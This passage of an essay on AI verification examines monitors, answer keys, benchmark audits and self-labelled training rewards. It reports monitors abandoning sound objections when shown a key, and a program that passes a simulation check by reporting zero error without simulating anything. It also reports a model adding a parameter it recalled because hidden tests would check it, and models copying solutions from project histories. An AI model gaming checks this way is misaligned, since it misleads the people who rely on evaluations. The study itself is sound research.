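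Committing to a verdict before seeing the answer key also doesn't stop a verifier from abandoning a good objection afterward. Models often change a verdict merely because they are asked to, so Yeadon and colleagues subtracted the changes that occurred when models were asked to reconsider without seeing the answer. After that correction, seeing the key made monitors withdraw their flags 41 percentage points more often on sound solutions, where withdrawing was right, and 19 points more often on faulty solutions with right answers, where it was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro distinguished the two kinds of solution fairly well, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B withdrew flags about as often on both.

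A supervisor could instead keep two verdicts, using the key only to judge the answer and an unaided verifier only to judge the argument. This stops the key from influencing the verdict on the argument, but doesn't make that verdict more accurate. On solutions with right answers, the monitors' balanced accuracy without a key was 0.586, and certification raised it only to 0.597.

*GRACE* (2026), a data set about Canadian law, applies a similar idea to the candidate's conclusion. Its judge model must work through the statute and, for questions about a particular case, decide the outcome before reading the candidate's conclusion. This protects the judge from being swayed by a persuasive conclusion, but the judge then relies on an answer key it made itself, as many unaided verifiers in mathematics do.

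Hiding the conclusion altogether worked poorly in physics. When monitors saw one step at a time and nothing after it, balanced accuracy fell to 0.614 and they located the first false step in only 19.6% of cases. Part of the drop comes from the design, because a monitor that judges each step separately has more chances to raise a false alarm.

Better instructions help somewhat with the opposite problem, where the grader ignores the key. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference cut its loss on the randomly swapped SciQ questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, although it reduced the loss when the false reference was plausible.

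Testing any remedy for faulty arguments will take more cases than the physics study had. In eight of its 24 solutions, the error occurred in a side exploration or the model repaired it later. In seven, the error was in a claim the question hadn't asked about, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that didn't affect the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of these, the model had to count the values below 14 and claimed that two were exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so the claim is false but the count is right. The lead author also had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions, and knew the reference answers at the time.

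The swap experiment uses more solutions and is easy to repeat. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that anyone measuring how well a verifier checks reasoning should routinely change only the supplied answer and count how many verdicts change.

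## When the key is wrong or the problem does not settle the answer

The false keys in those experiments were deliberate, but ordinary keys contain mistakes too. A key is only a record of the right answer, so an error in it doesn't change the true verdict v. If someone had mistyped the key to the round-table problem as 1404, the answer 1440 would still be correct, but a verifier that compared it with the key would reject it.

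A problem can also leave out something its answer depends on. The key then records one person's assumption, and a solver who assumed something else has made no mistake. Careful work on the problem can correct a wrong key, but it can't recover a requirement that was left out.

### Audits of answer keys and tests

Four audits found faults in a large share of some well-known problem collections. Their percentages can't be compared directly because the auditors chose their samples in very different ways.

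| Collection | Problems examined | How the auditors chose them | Faulty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 99 | Text-only questions with exact answers that need several steps of reasoning | 16 |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | Whole collection | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | Those that one model did not solve reliably | At least 59.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 286 of 731 | Those that an automated filter flagged | 27.4 or 34.1 of all 731 |

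The physics figure comes from Yeadon and colleagues, who checked the questions before using them to test monitors. They started with 228 questions on physics and related subjects, then removed any that had images, lacked exact-match answers or needed only recall. Of the 99 they read closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Against the original keys, a perfect solver would have scored about 84 per cent. Before the experiment, the team corrected the keys for 14 of the 79 questions it kept. Without those corrections, the monitors would have received a faulty reference for 42 of the 237 solutions.

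FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours and some days. FrontierMath's makers first estimated that 7 per cent of the problems were faulty, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. A revision on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Checking the answer key to such a problem can take about as much work as solving it, which may be why the first estimate was so low.

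The 42 per cent can include faulty problems as well as wrong keys. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a public sample problem whose statement contained a meaningless formula. The problem's author confirmed the mistake, which apparently nobody had reported before.

The other two collections test whether a model can repair or extend real software. In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a bug report and the project's code, and hidden tests check its changes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent), even though three experts had approved every problem in the collection in 2024.

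Models are likely to fail problems with faulty tests, so this sample was bound to contain many of them. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4 per cent of the whole collection would be faulty, and a solver that failed only those 82 problems would score 83.6 per cent. The best reported score at the time was 80.9 per cent, which left little room for honest improvement.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigating agents and a researcher then judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter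 passed, so the counts exclude any broken tasks it missed.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. This is closer to OpenAI's result than it looks, because OpenAI's "broken" tasks include some that are easy to pass because their tests are too weak. Weak tests were the main fault in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4 per cent according to the engineers. Excluding those tasks lowers OpenAI's two figures to about 23 and 25 per cent.

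### Faulty programs that pass the official tests

Weak tests let incorrect programs pass. For example, the 1,046 UOJ-Bench programs that Deng and colleagues gave to Arbiter had passed the official tests before other users found inputs that broke them. A program that fails on a legal input is wrong even if it passed the official tests, because the problem statement defines correctness and the tests cover only some of the inputs it allows.

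Without the official tests, GPT-5.5 found a working counterexample for 77 per cent of these programs and Arbiter for 51 per cent. Auxiliary information therefore exposed faults that the privileged tests had missed. The programs were collected because someone had already broken them, so they don't show how often official tests miss a fault.

The contest site Codeforces lets its users attack one another's accepted programs in this way. *Codehacks* (2025) counted 1,002,339 attempts, of which 393,382 succeeded. Another 15.4 per cent never ran because the input broke the problem's rules. Relying on a counterexample therefore requires a reliable check that it is legal, and *CodeHacker* (2026) tests that check before using it. Its agent tries illegal inputs that the check should reject and unusual legal ones that it should accept, such as a list of length 1.

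Liu and colleagues found two false acceptances in their own hidden verifiers. One verifier gave full marks for passing at least 90 per cent of the cases. The cases were 13 circuit designs, so a program that got one wrong could still score 92 per cent. The verifier accepted such a program even though a logic solver had proved one of its circuits incorrect. A tolerance like this makes sense for measurements but not for proven errors.

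The other verifier judged fluid simulation software. A 134-line program could get full marks without simulating anything, by evaluating formulas printed in the specification and reporting an error of zero. The verifier accepted the reported error instead of computing it from the program's output. Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that passing this task showed that a model had written a genuine simulator. The strongest models had written one, but passing did not require it.

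### Problems that leave something out

One physics question from Humanity's Last Exam concerns fatigue life, the number of times a part can be loaded before it fails. The solution uses Basquin's law, in which the stress a part can withstand falls as a power of the number of load cycles. The solver has to choose a maximum number of cycles because the question doesn't give one. The answer key uses 10⁷, but Yeadon and colleagues found that 10⁶ is an equally standard choice. If the exponent in the law were −0.1, a plausible value for a metal, choosing 10⁶ instead would raise the permitted stress by 26 per cent. The researchers dropped the question, along with three about imaginary universes whose rules were too loose to give a unique answer.

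Software tests can require things that the problem description doesn't mention. One SWE-bench Verified task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task, so a working solution that uses a different name fails immediately. Another task describes one fault in a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic. Its tests come from a change that repaired three faults, and OpenAI saw models fix the described fault but fail on the other two. Of the 138 audited problems, 35.5 per cent had tests that required a particular implementation, and 18.8 per cent had tests for functions that the description left out.

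Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in a task involving foreign currencies. Three models produced identical figures that contradicted the reference program's. The program applied a scale factor that the specification never defined, so no model could have derived the program's figures from the specification.

Agreement between models also exposed an ordinary mistake in a key. In a task about control software, three models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference. This time the specification contained a worked example, and the reference contradicted it. The researchers had missed the mistake because they tested the verifier by running the reference program through it, which only compared the program with itself.

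However, agreement among candidates doesn't prove the key wrong. In a geometry task, four candidates agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The shape had edges that crossed. The program that prepared the task repaired the shape before measuring it, but the grading program measured it unrepaired. When several candidates agree on an answer that differs from the key, a supervisor has good reason to inspect the problem, the data and the grading code as well as the key.

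### What a missing requirement is worth

The argument that some checking needs privileged information assumed that the problem and the candidate determine the verdict. When the problem omits a requirement, they don't, and the privileged information supplies a missing fact as well as saving work.

Take the largest-sum problem and delete the words "at least one number". The statement no longer says whether an empty stretch counts. If it does, its sum is 0, and the program that prints 0 for the list −5, −2 is correct. If it doesn't, the right output is −2 and the program is wrong. Suppose that both readings are equally likely. For this problem and this candidate,

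H(V | X, Y) = 0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) + 0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

Now the supervisor receives a hidden test, K, that gives the expected output for −5, −2. This reveals which reading the setter intended, so H(V | X, Y, K) = 0 and the test is worth one bit:

I(V; K | X, Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

With the original wording, the same test was worth nothing in Shannon's sense, because the statement already determined the output.

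More computation can't supply this bit. If Z is generated from x and y alone, whether it is a critique, a trace or the result of a vote among ten thousand models, H(V | X, Y, Z) is still 1 bit. A verifier of any size without outside information will be right about this program half the time on average. A yes-or-no answer from the person who set the problem would supply the missing bit.

Knowledge of common practice can reduce the uncertainty. If nine setters in ten exclude the empty stretch, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and a verifier that assumes this reading will be right 90 per cent of the time. But this knowledge comes from experience with other problems, and more computation will not remove the remaining 10 per cent error rate. The uncertainty also depends on the candidate. A verifier can reject a program that prints 6 for the public sample without a hidden test, because the correct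 answer is 7 on either reading.

The missing item can contain more information than is needed to determine the verdict. Suppose an undefined scale factor is equally likely to be 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Learning the factor removes 2 bits of uncertainty. A candidate answer that used a factor of 1 has a one-in-four chance of matching the reference, so the uncertainty about its verdict is only 0.81 bits.

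A very unreasonable requirement can leave almost no uncertainty about a test's verdict. If a hidden test required one of a thousand equally plausible function names, any candidate would have a 0.1 per cent chance of passing, and the entropy of the verdict would be about 0.01 bits. A supervisor could predict with near certainty that the candidate would fail without knowing whether its code worked. Entropy therefore doesn't measure how unfair a hidden requirement is.

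If we defined x to include everything the setter meant, the problem and the candidate would again determine the verdict, as originally assumed. But neither the solver nor the supervisor would have the whole problem, so the missing fact would still have to come from the setter.

### Facts held in the environment

Sometimes the written task leaves out a fact that the solver can look up. In one task from *Gym-Anything*, an AI agent must use flight-management software to add up the minutes one operator flew in October 2023. The instruction doesn't give the flight lengths. The verifier receives the total, 135 minutes, which is known because the setup scripts created two flights for that operator and month, one of 45 minutes and one of 90.

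Nobody could work out 135 from the instruction alone. But the agent is supposed to open the software and find the flights, so it makes more sense to count the software's starting state as part of the problem. The problem then settles the answer, and a supervisor with access to the same software can get the total by adding two numbers.

A verifier that has only the instruction and a recording of the agent's screen has less information. If the agent never opened the second flight, the recording may show only the first, and 45 minutes may look right. The total from the setup scripts gives this verifier information in Shannon's sense, because the recording doesn't determine the total.

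Verifiers with such facts and a checklist agreed with human judges on 93.3 per cent of 60 attempts, compared with 81.7 per cent for a model that watched the recording and gave a single verdict. Only the first method used a checklist, so the facts may not account for the whole gap.

Facts taken from an environment can also be wrong. In an astronomy task, the agent must estimate a planet's size from the light it blocks as it crosses its star. The verifier's notes list a radius of about 1.79 times Jupiter's, but the formula in the same notes gives about 1.84 for the listed dimming of 1.4 per cent. Rounding may explain part of the difference, but a verifier that accepted only 1.79 would reject a correct calculation from the numbers in its own notes.

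### Whether a hidden requirement is fair

Failing a hidden requirement is poor evidence against a solver that had no way to discover it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* argues that the benchmark tests whether a model can "read maintainers' minds" or has memorised their code.

Tests can fairly enforce an unstated requirement if a solver can infer it, since real clients have unstated requirements too and a good engineer is expected to meet many of them. If every similar function in a project returns a list, for example, the tests can reasonably reject a solution that returns something else. The agents in OpenAI's second audit had access to each project's code, partly to separate ambiguities that nearby code resolves from requirements that nothing in the project reveals.

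The reply doesn't justify the `get_annotation` test, which required a name that the solver had no reason to choose. It also leaves out that an engineer can ask the client questions. OpenAI points out that people wrote these bug reports and tests for human collaboration, often with long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The benchmark keeps the first message and the final tests but removes the conversation in between. A fairer simulation of client work would let the solver ask questions, or give it credit for stating its assumption.

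A solver can also get the missing fact from having seen the answer before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, a Django task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from around Django 4.1 and added it because "hidden tests will check new behavior".

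The scores on SWE-bench Pro look suspicious for the same reason. The best pass rate reached 80.3 per cent, yet by OpenAI's figures around a quarter of the tasks had faults other than weak tests. A lucky guess may be enough to pass some of those tasks, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

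Fairness to the solver matters less when the verdict is only about the product. A client who needs all three faults in the root-finding function repaired can reasonably refuse a change that repairs one, even if the solver was told about only one. But it would be a mistake to measure the solver's skill by that refusal. Using it as a training reward would be worse, because the solver could earn the reward only by guessing or remembering the project.

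The problem setter can usually fix the fault by stating the requirement. The fatigue question needs only the words "assume a maximum of 10⁷ cycles", and the diagram task needs only the name of the function. If the setter doesn't want to choose, the verifier can accept either number of cycles, as long as the solver states which one the solution uses.

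## Where privileged information comes from, and how far verifiers can do without it

Problem setters can say which reading they intended because they chose it. Answer keys come from more varied sources, and the source determines whether a key is privileged for a particular supervisor. It helps to imagine that a key's owner has lost it and has only the problem left.

| Source of the key | Who could make it again from the problem | Kind of information |
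|---|---|---|
| An expert's solution | A supervisor who can pay a similar expert | Auxiliary for that supervisor, privileged for others |
| A stronger model's answer | Anyone who can run the model | Auxiliary with access to the model, privileged without it |
| A majority vote over a model's own samples | Anyone who can run the model | Auxiliary |
| An answer chosen before its problem existed | Perhaps nobody, including its maker | Privileged |
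| A later event | Nobody, because it takes an observation | Privileged, and new information in Shannon's sense |

Later events include experimental results as well as the outcomes of forecasts. The laws of nature may settle whether a proposed catalyst works, but a supervisor normally has to run an experiment to find out. The result isn't auxiliary, even if the supervisor owns a laboratory, because it comes from observing the world and not from the proposal alone. The next word of a document is a similar case, since the earlier words rarely determine it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that reward a model for predicting the next word of ordinary text. Nobody has to prepare a key for these methods, because the text already contains the word.

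### Answers planted in advance

Most answer keys come from someone solving a problem. To plant an answer, a person instead chooses the answer first and builds the problem from it. For an integration problem, they can choose the function x² sin x, differentiate it to get 2x sin x + x² cos x, and ask for a function with that derivative. They then know the answer without having to integrate, which is generally much harder than differentiating by a few simple rules.

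A developer can plant a bug in the same way, by changing one line of a working program and asking for a repair. For example, a correct program for the largest-sum problem can start its best value at the first number in the list and record each running total before any reset. Changing that starting value to 0 produces the faulty program from the opening section. The original program is then the answer key and supplies the expected output for any test.

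A planted answer is the clearest case of privileged information because the maker's knowledge never came from the finished problem. An expert who loses an answer key can solve the problem again, but someone who loses a planted answer may be no more able to recover it than anyone else. Suppose someone multiplies either two primes of 300 digits or three primes of 200 digits and asks how many prime factors the product has. The maker knows the answer from having chosen the primes, but nobody knows a practical way to work it out from the product, so a verifier given only the product and the candidate answer "3" has no practical way to check it.

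A verifier may not need a planted answer, even when that answer is privileged. A supervisor who can't integrate may be unable to recover the planted answer x² sin x, but can differentiate any candidate and compare the result with the original integrand. LADDER, a system described by He, Zuo and colleagues, checks proposed integrals by evaluating them numerically at sampled points. This numerical check is better than comparing the candidate with the key as text, which would reject x² sin x + 5 even though it is also correct.

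Planted keys can be faulty too. Changing a line sometimes leaves a program's behaviour the same, so there is nothing to repair. The original program may also contain a bug that nobody planted, and a candidate that fixes it won't match the key. The main limitation is that people rarely plant the problems they need to solve, such as a bug that a customer reports, so planted answers are mostly useful for training and testing.

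Running a program can also produce an answer key without an expert, but that key is auxiliary because anyone with the same code and an interpreter can reproduce it. For example, Absolute Zero, a system that trains on problems it creates, gets its reference solutions by executing code.

### When a model replaces the key

A key can stop being privileged without any change to the problem. Once a model reliably solves a class of problems, its answer can replace the recorded one, and the key becomes auxiliary for anyone who can run the model. Competition mathematics is now much closer to this point. Models regularly solve MathArena problems whose official answers remain private, and the system in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* proved every problem in PutnamBench.

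An answer key stops being privileged at different times for different supervisors. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, took 64 answers from the small model Qwen3-4B-Base to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The most common answer was right for 74.7 per cent of the problems, but wrong for 66 of the 134 hardest. For a supervisor with only this model, many of the answer keys are still privileged, even if a supervisor with a frontier model could reproduce them all.

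A model's answer doesn't have to be perfect to be a useful key. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time, candidates are right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent and never produce the same wrong answer. Every candidate that matches the model's answer is then correct, but the comparison also rejects 5 per cent of the correct candidates, so about one rejection in ten is a mistake. This result depends mostly on the assumption that wrong answers never match, because a misreading shared by the model and the candidate would lead to a false acceptance.

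One objection to calling such a key auxiliary is that the supervisor can trust the model only after checking it against other keys. As with program tests, the model must answer about 299 keyed problems without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1 per cent. If some of those keys are wrong, someone also has to investigate the disagreements.

I think the objection is right about how trust begins, but it doesn't make every later key privileged. A few hundred keys can support using the model on many thousands of new problems, if those problems resemble the tested ones. That condition is hard to meet where a substitute key would be most valuable, because nobody has tested the model on problems harder than any with recorded answers.

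Supervisors have some ways to test a model without existing answer keys. A proof checker can confirm the model's proofs, and supervisors can create as many keyed tests as they want by choosing answers first and building problems from them. But these planted tests are biased. For example, differentiating a chosen function produces only integrals with neat answers, so solving them is weak evidence that the model can handle an integral from an engineering project, which may not have a neat answer.

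### Training with the key and judging without it

A supervisor can also use keys to train a verifier that works without them. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write 100 solutions to each of several thousand school mathematics problems. They labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the key, then trained a second model to predict the label from the problem and the solution. For a new problem, this verifier ranked 100 solutions and the system submitted the highest-ranked one. With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to write solutions.

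The trained verifier reads only x and y, but what it learns depends on the distinctions that can be drawn using the keys. Labels based on final answers count a faulty argument with a right answer as correct, so a verifier trained on them learns to accept such arguments. A verifier can learn more from richer training material. Arbiter, for instance, learned from private tests and reference solutions that it doesn't see when it judges a program.

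In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim suggests going further and giving a learned verifier the same extra material that human graders use. He also compares two ways to use a keyed data set: training a solver directly, or learning a verifier and then searching for a solution it accepts. He considers the second better for someone with unlimited computation. Search can turn a verifier into a solver, but a solver doesn't always yield a verifier, because it needs to produce only some of the correct solutions. For example, a program that prints one valid colouring of a network can't check a different colouring.

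The difference disappears for AIME problems, since each has only one right answer and a reliable solver can check a candidate by comparing it with its own answer. Kim's argument also assumes that the learned verifier remains reliable throughout the search. A long search against a fallible verifier will find wrong solutions that it accepts, much as repeated sampling finds wrong solutions that pass weak tests.

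### How much correct reasoning a verifier must see

In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) worked out how many examples are enough to learn a verifier for step-by-step solutions. The verifier takes a problem and the steps so far, and classifies the latest step as valid or invalid. It checks the steps in order and marks the first one it rejects as the first error. The learner chooses from a class H of possible verifiers, and the main results assume that one of them is perfect.

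In the simplest setting, the learner sees random solutions, some correct and some faulty. Someone has labelled each as correct or marked its first false step. The learner picks any verifier in H that agrees with all the labels. To have an error rate of at most ε on new solutions from the same source, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

m = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples, where |H| is the number of verifiers in the class. The reason is that a verifier with an error rate above ε agrees with m random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. With enough examples, it is unlikely that any such verifier in H survives. For a million verifiers, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 369 examples. For a trillion verifiers, it gives only 645.

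These labels can be hard to get, as the disagreements over first false steps in the physics study showed. The guarantee also fails once a solver reacts to the verifier. If the verifier rejects the sixth step, the solver may change that step and try again until a solution passes. The new solutions don't come from the source that supplied the examples, so the 5 per cent error rate need not apply.

Balcan and colleagues therefore study a stronger goal. For most new problems, the verifier must reject every faulty solution, including ones unlike any in the training data. One way to reach this goal requires that each training problem have only a few correct solutions and that a "gold standard" source supply them all. Any departure from those solutions then serves as an example of an error. The same formula applies, with m now counting problems, so 369 problems with all their correct solutions are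 enough in the example above. A legitimate solution that the source would not produce still counts as wrong.

If there is only one gold solution per problem, a solver can use this kind of verifier to find it. Suppose the solution has ten steps, with 50 options for each. The solver can try options for the first step until the verifier accepts one, then do the same for each later step, and finish in at most 500 checks. This works because the verifier rejects any step off the recorded path, even a valid step that doesn't help reach a solution. When a verifier judges only complete solutions, solving can remain far harder than checking.

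Most hard problems have too many correct solutions to list. If the learner sees one random correct solution per problem, it can keep every verifier in H that accepts all the examples, and accept a new solution only when all the remaining verifiers do. It never accepts a faulty solution, because the perfect verifier is always among those that remain. But it may need a number of examples proportional to |H| before it accepts most correct solutions.

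A simple class of a million verifiers shows why. Each verifier rejects a different group of solutions and accepts the rest. A correct solution eliminates only the one verifier that rejects it, so at least 750,000 verifiers remain after 250,000 examples. Balcan and colleagues prove that any method that accepts half the correct solutions then has at least a one-in-three chance of also accepting faulty ones.

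Some classes of verifiers need fewer examples. Suppose each verifier permits a different subset of 20 axioms, which also makes about a million verifiers. If the learner permits only the axioms it has seen in correct solutions, the number of examples it needs grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of verifiers.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) gives a similar result for a verifier that learns from one case at a time. If the verifier may make both kinds of error, it can keep its total mistakes to the order of log |H|. If it must never accept a faulty solution, some classes force it to make at least |H| − 1 mistakes.

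In all the settings that Balcan and colleagues analyse, someone has to provide correct reasoning during training. Their results show how a supervisor can then do without it on new problems.

### Rewards from the model's own answers

A developer without an answer key or other privileged information can have the model label its own work. In majority-vote training, the model answers a problem several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. Other methods reward answers the model is confident in.

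He, Zuo and colleagues show that such rewards mostly strengthen what the model already prefers. For a majority vote, the largest possible effect of one update on a problem is

new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β),

where β again sets the price of drifting from the earlier model. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers to the round-table problem are 4320 and 35 per cent are 1440. With β = 1, a full update would raise the share of 4320 to 64 per cent and lower that of 1440 to 21 per cent. Actual training moves only part of the way at each step, but if the majority answer stays the same, the model eventually gives it every time.

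*Co-RL* (2026) proves that, in a simplified case with two competing labels, right and wrong, training raises the probability of a correct answer if it starts above one half and lowers it if it starts below. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) treats training as a race between the leading answers, in which chance affects the winner even when each step is small.

He, Zuo and colleagues compared majority-vote training with ordinary training that uses an answer key, on the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The two did about equally well at first on three sets of competition problems. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewards based on confidence failed in other ways. One led to very short answers, and two others led to repetitive text, which the model could predict with confidence.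 Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse.

They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. Its main answer switched between right and wrong on only three, and on the other 22 the model became more certain of the answer it already had, right or wrong. Yet training on problems where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong could correct its answers to two other problems.

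Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation for this result. A training step adds up the adjustments from a batch of problems and applies the total to parameters that all the problems share. In their measurements, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong labels therefore do little damage if their errors point in unrelated directions, because the errors partly cancel when added. In a batch of 256 problems, an adjustment common to all of them grows 256-fold, while unrelated errors grow only about 16-fold.

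They tested this by corrupting correct labels and comparing the expected update with the one from the true key. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point the same way, and a negative cosine means they point partly in opposite directions. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels at random left the estimated cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, reduced it to 0.29. Flipping 31 per cent by that rule reduced it to −0.13. Majority voting gave 0.997, so its errors behaved like the random ones.

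Even so, training with the key kept an advantage. After 20 steps, majority-vote training had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 from keyed training. But the most common of 64 answers was right for 77.2 per cent of problems after majority-vote training and 84.5 per cent after keyed training, up from 74.7 per cent before training, which suggests that majority-vote training had mostly made the model more consistent. The experiment used short runs of one model, and the authors expect worse results where a model makes the same mistake on many problems. For example, a model that habitually reads "no two of them" as "not all of them" would mislabel many counting problems in the same way.

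Developers have tried to make the labels safer by discarding those with weak agreement or by measuring confidence in individual steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that such measures reduce the tendency to confirm mistakes, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Some systems generate the problems as well. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, argue that this shifts curation to an "anchor", such as a recorded answer, a Python interpreter or a majority vote. If the anchor is a vote, its labels can become less accurate as the problems get harder.

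He, Zuo and colleagues expect external checks to stay equally reliable as models improve. This is reasonable for Lean's kernel but too optimistic for software tests. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models pass such tests more often.

### Learning only from rejections

If a check rejects reliably but accepts too much, a developer can train on the rejections alone. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* develops this idea into a method called NOPO. Its main comparison is with GRPO, a common RLVR method that samples a group of candidates for each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. When public tests supply the rewards, GRPO also reinforces wrong programs that happen to pass. NOPO works as follows:

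1. The model writes 16 candidates for a problem, and the verifier rejects some of them.
2. Training treats the accepted candidates as unlabelled and does not reinforce them directly.
3. It makes each rejected candidate less likely. The push is strong while the model is at least as likely to produce that candidate as it was before training, and it fades as the candidate becomes less likely.
4. It multiplies the push by the share of the group that the verifier accepted.

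If the verifier accepts four of the 16 candidates, each rejected one gets a weight of one quarter. If it accepts 12, each rejected one gets three quarters. If it accepts none, the model learns nothing from that problem, because making a rejected answer less likely would make other answers more likely, with no evidence that those are any better.

The figures below are Qwen3-4B's pass@k scores, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts was correct.

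| Test | Attempts | Untrained | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five benchmarks | 16 | 46.85 | 48.93 | 52.86 |
| CodeContests | 1 | 25.04 | 37.23 | 26.87 |
| CodeContests | 512 | 51.05 | 48.54 | 66.95 |
| Three other code collections, after training on CodeContests | 16 | 23.66 | 23.30 | 29.49 |

NOPO had the best average with 16 attempts, but GRPO was much better with one attempt. NOPO preserves a wider range of solutions, which helps only if something can pick out the correct one. A supervisor without hidden tests can't do this reliably, so pass@16 overstates what such a supervisor would gain.

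The five-benchmark average also comes from training and testing on the same problems, although training used only the partial checks. The results on other code collections are better evidence that the model learned something general. Not all of the gain comes from ignoring accepted candidates, since an earlier method that gives them a tenth of the weight of rejected ones averaged 50.69 on the five benchmarks.

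NOPO needs a verifier that rejects enough wrong work. On OlympiadBench, where the model checked its own solutions and missed most of its errors, NOPO scored 75.33 and GRPO scored 74.44. With the larger Qwen3-8B, NOPO scored slightly lower than GRPO (76.52 vs. 76.97).

The rejections must also be trustworthy, but a language model sometimes rejects a correct solution, so the researchers used the recorded answers to measure how often that happened.
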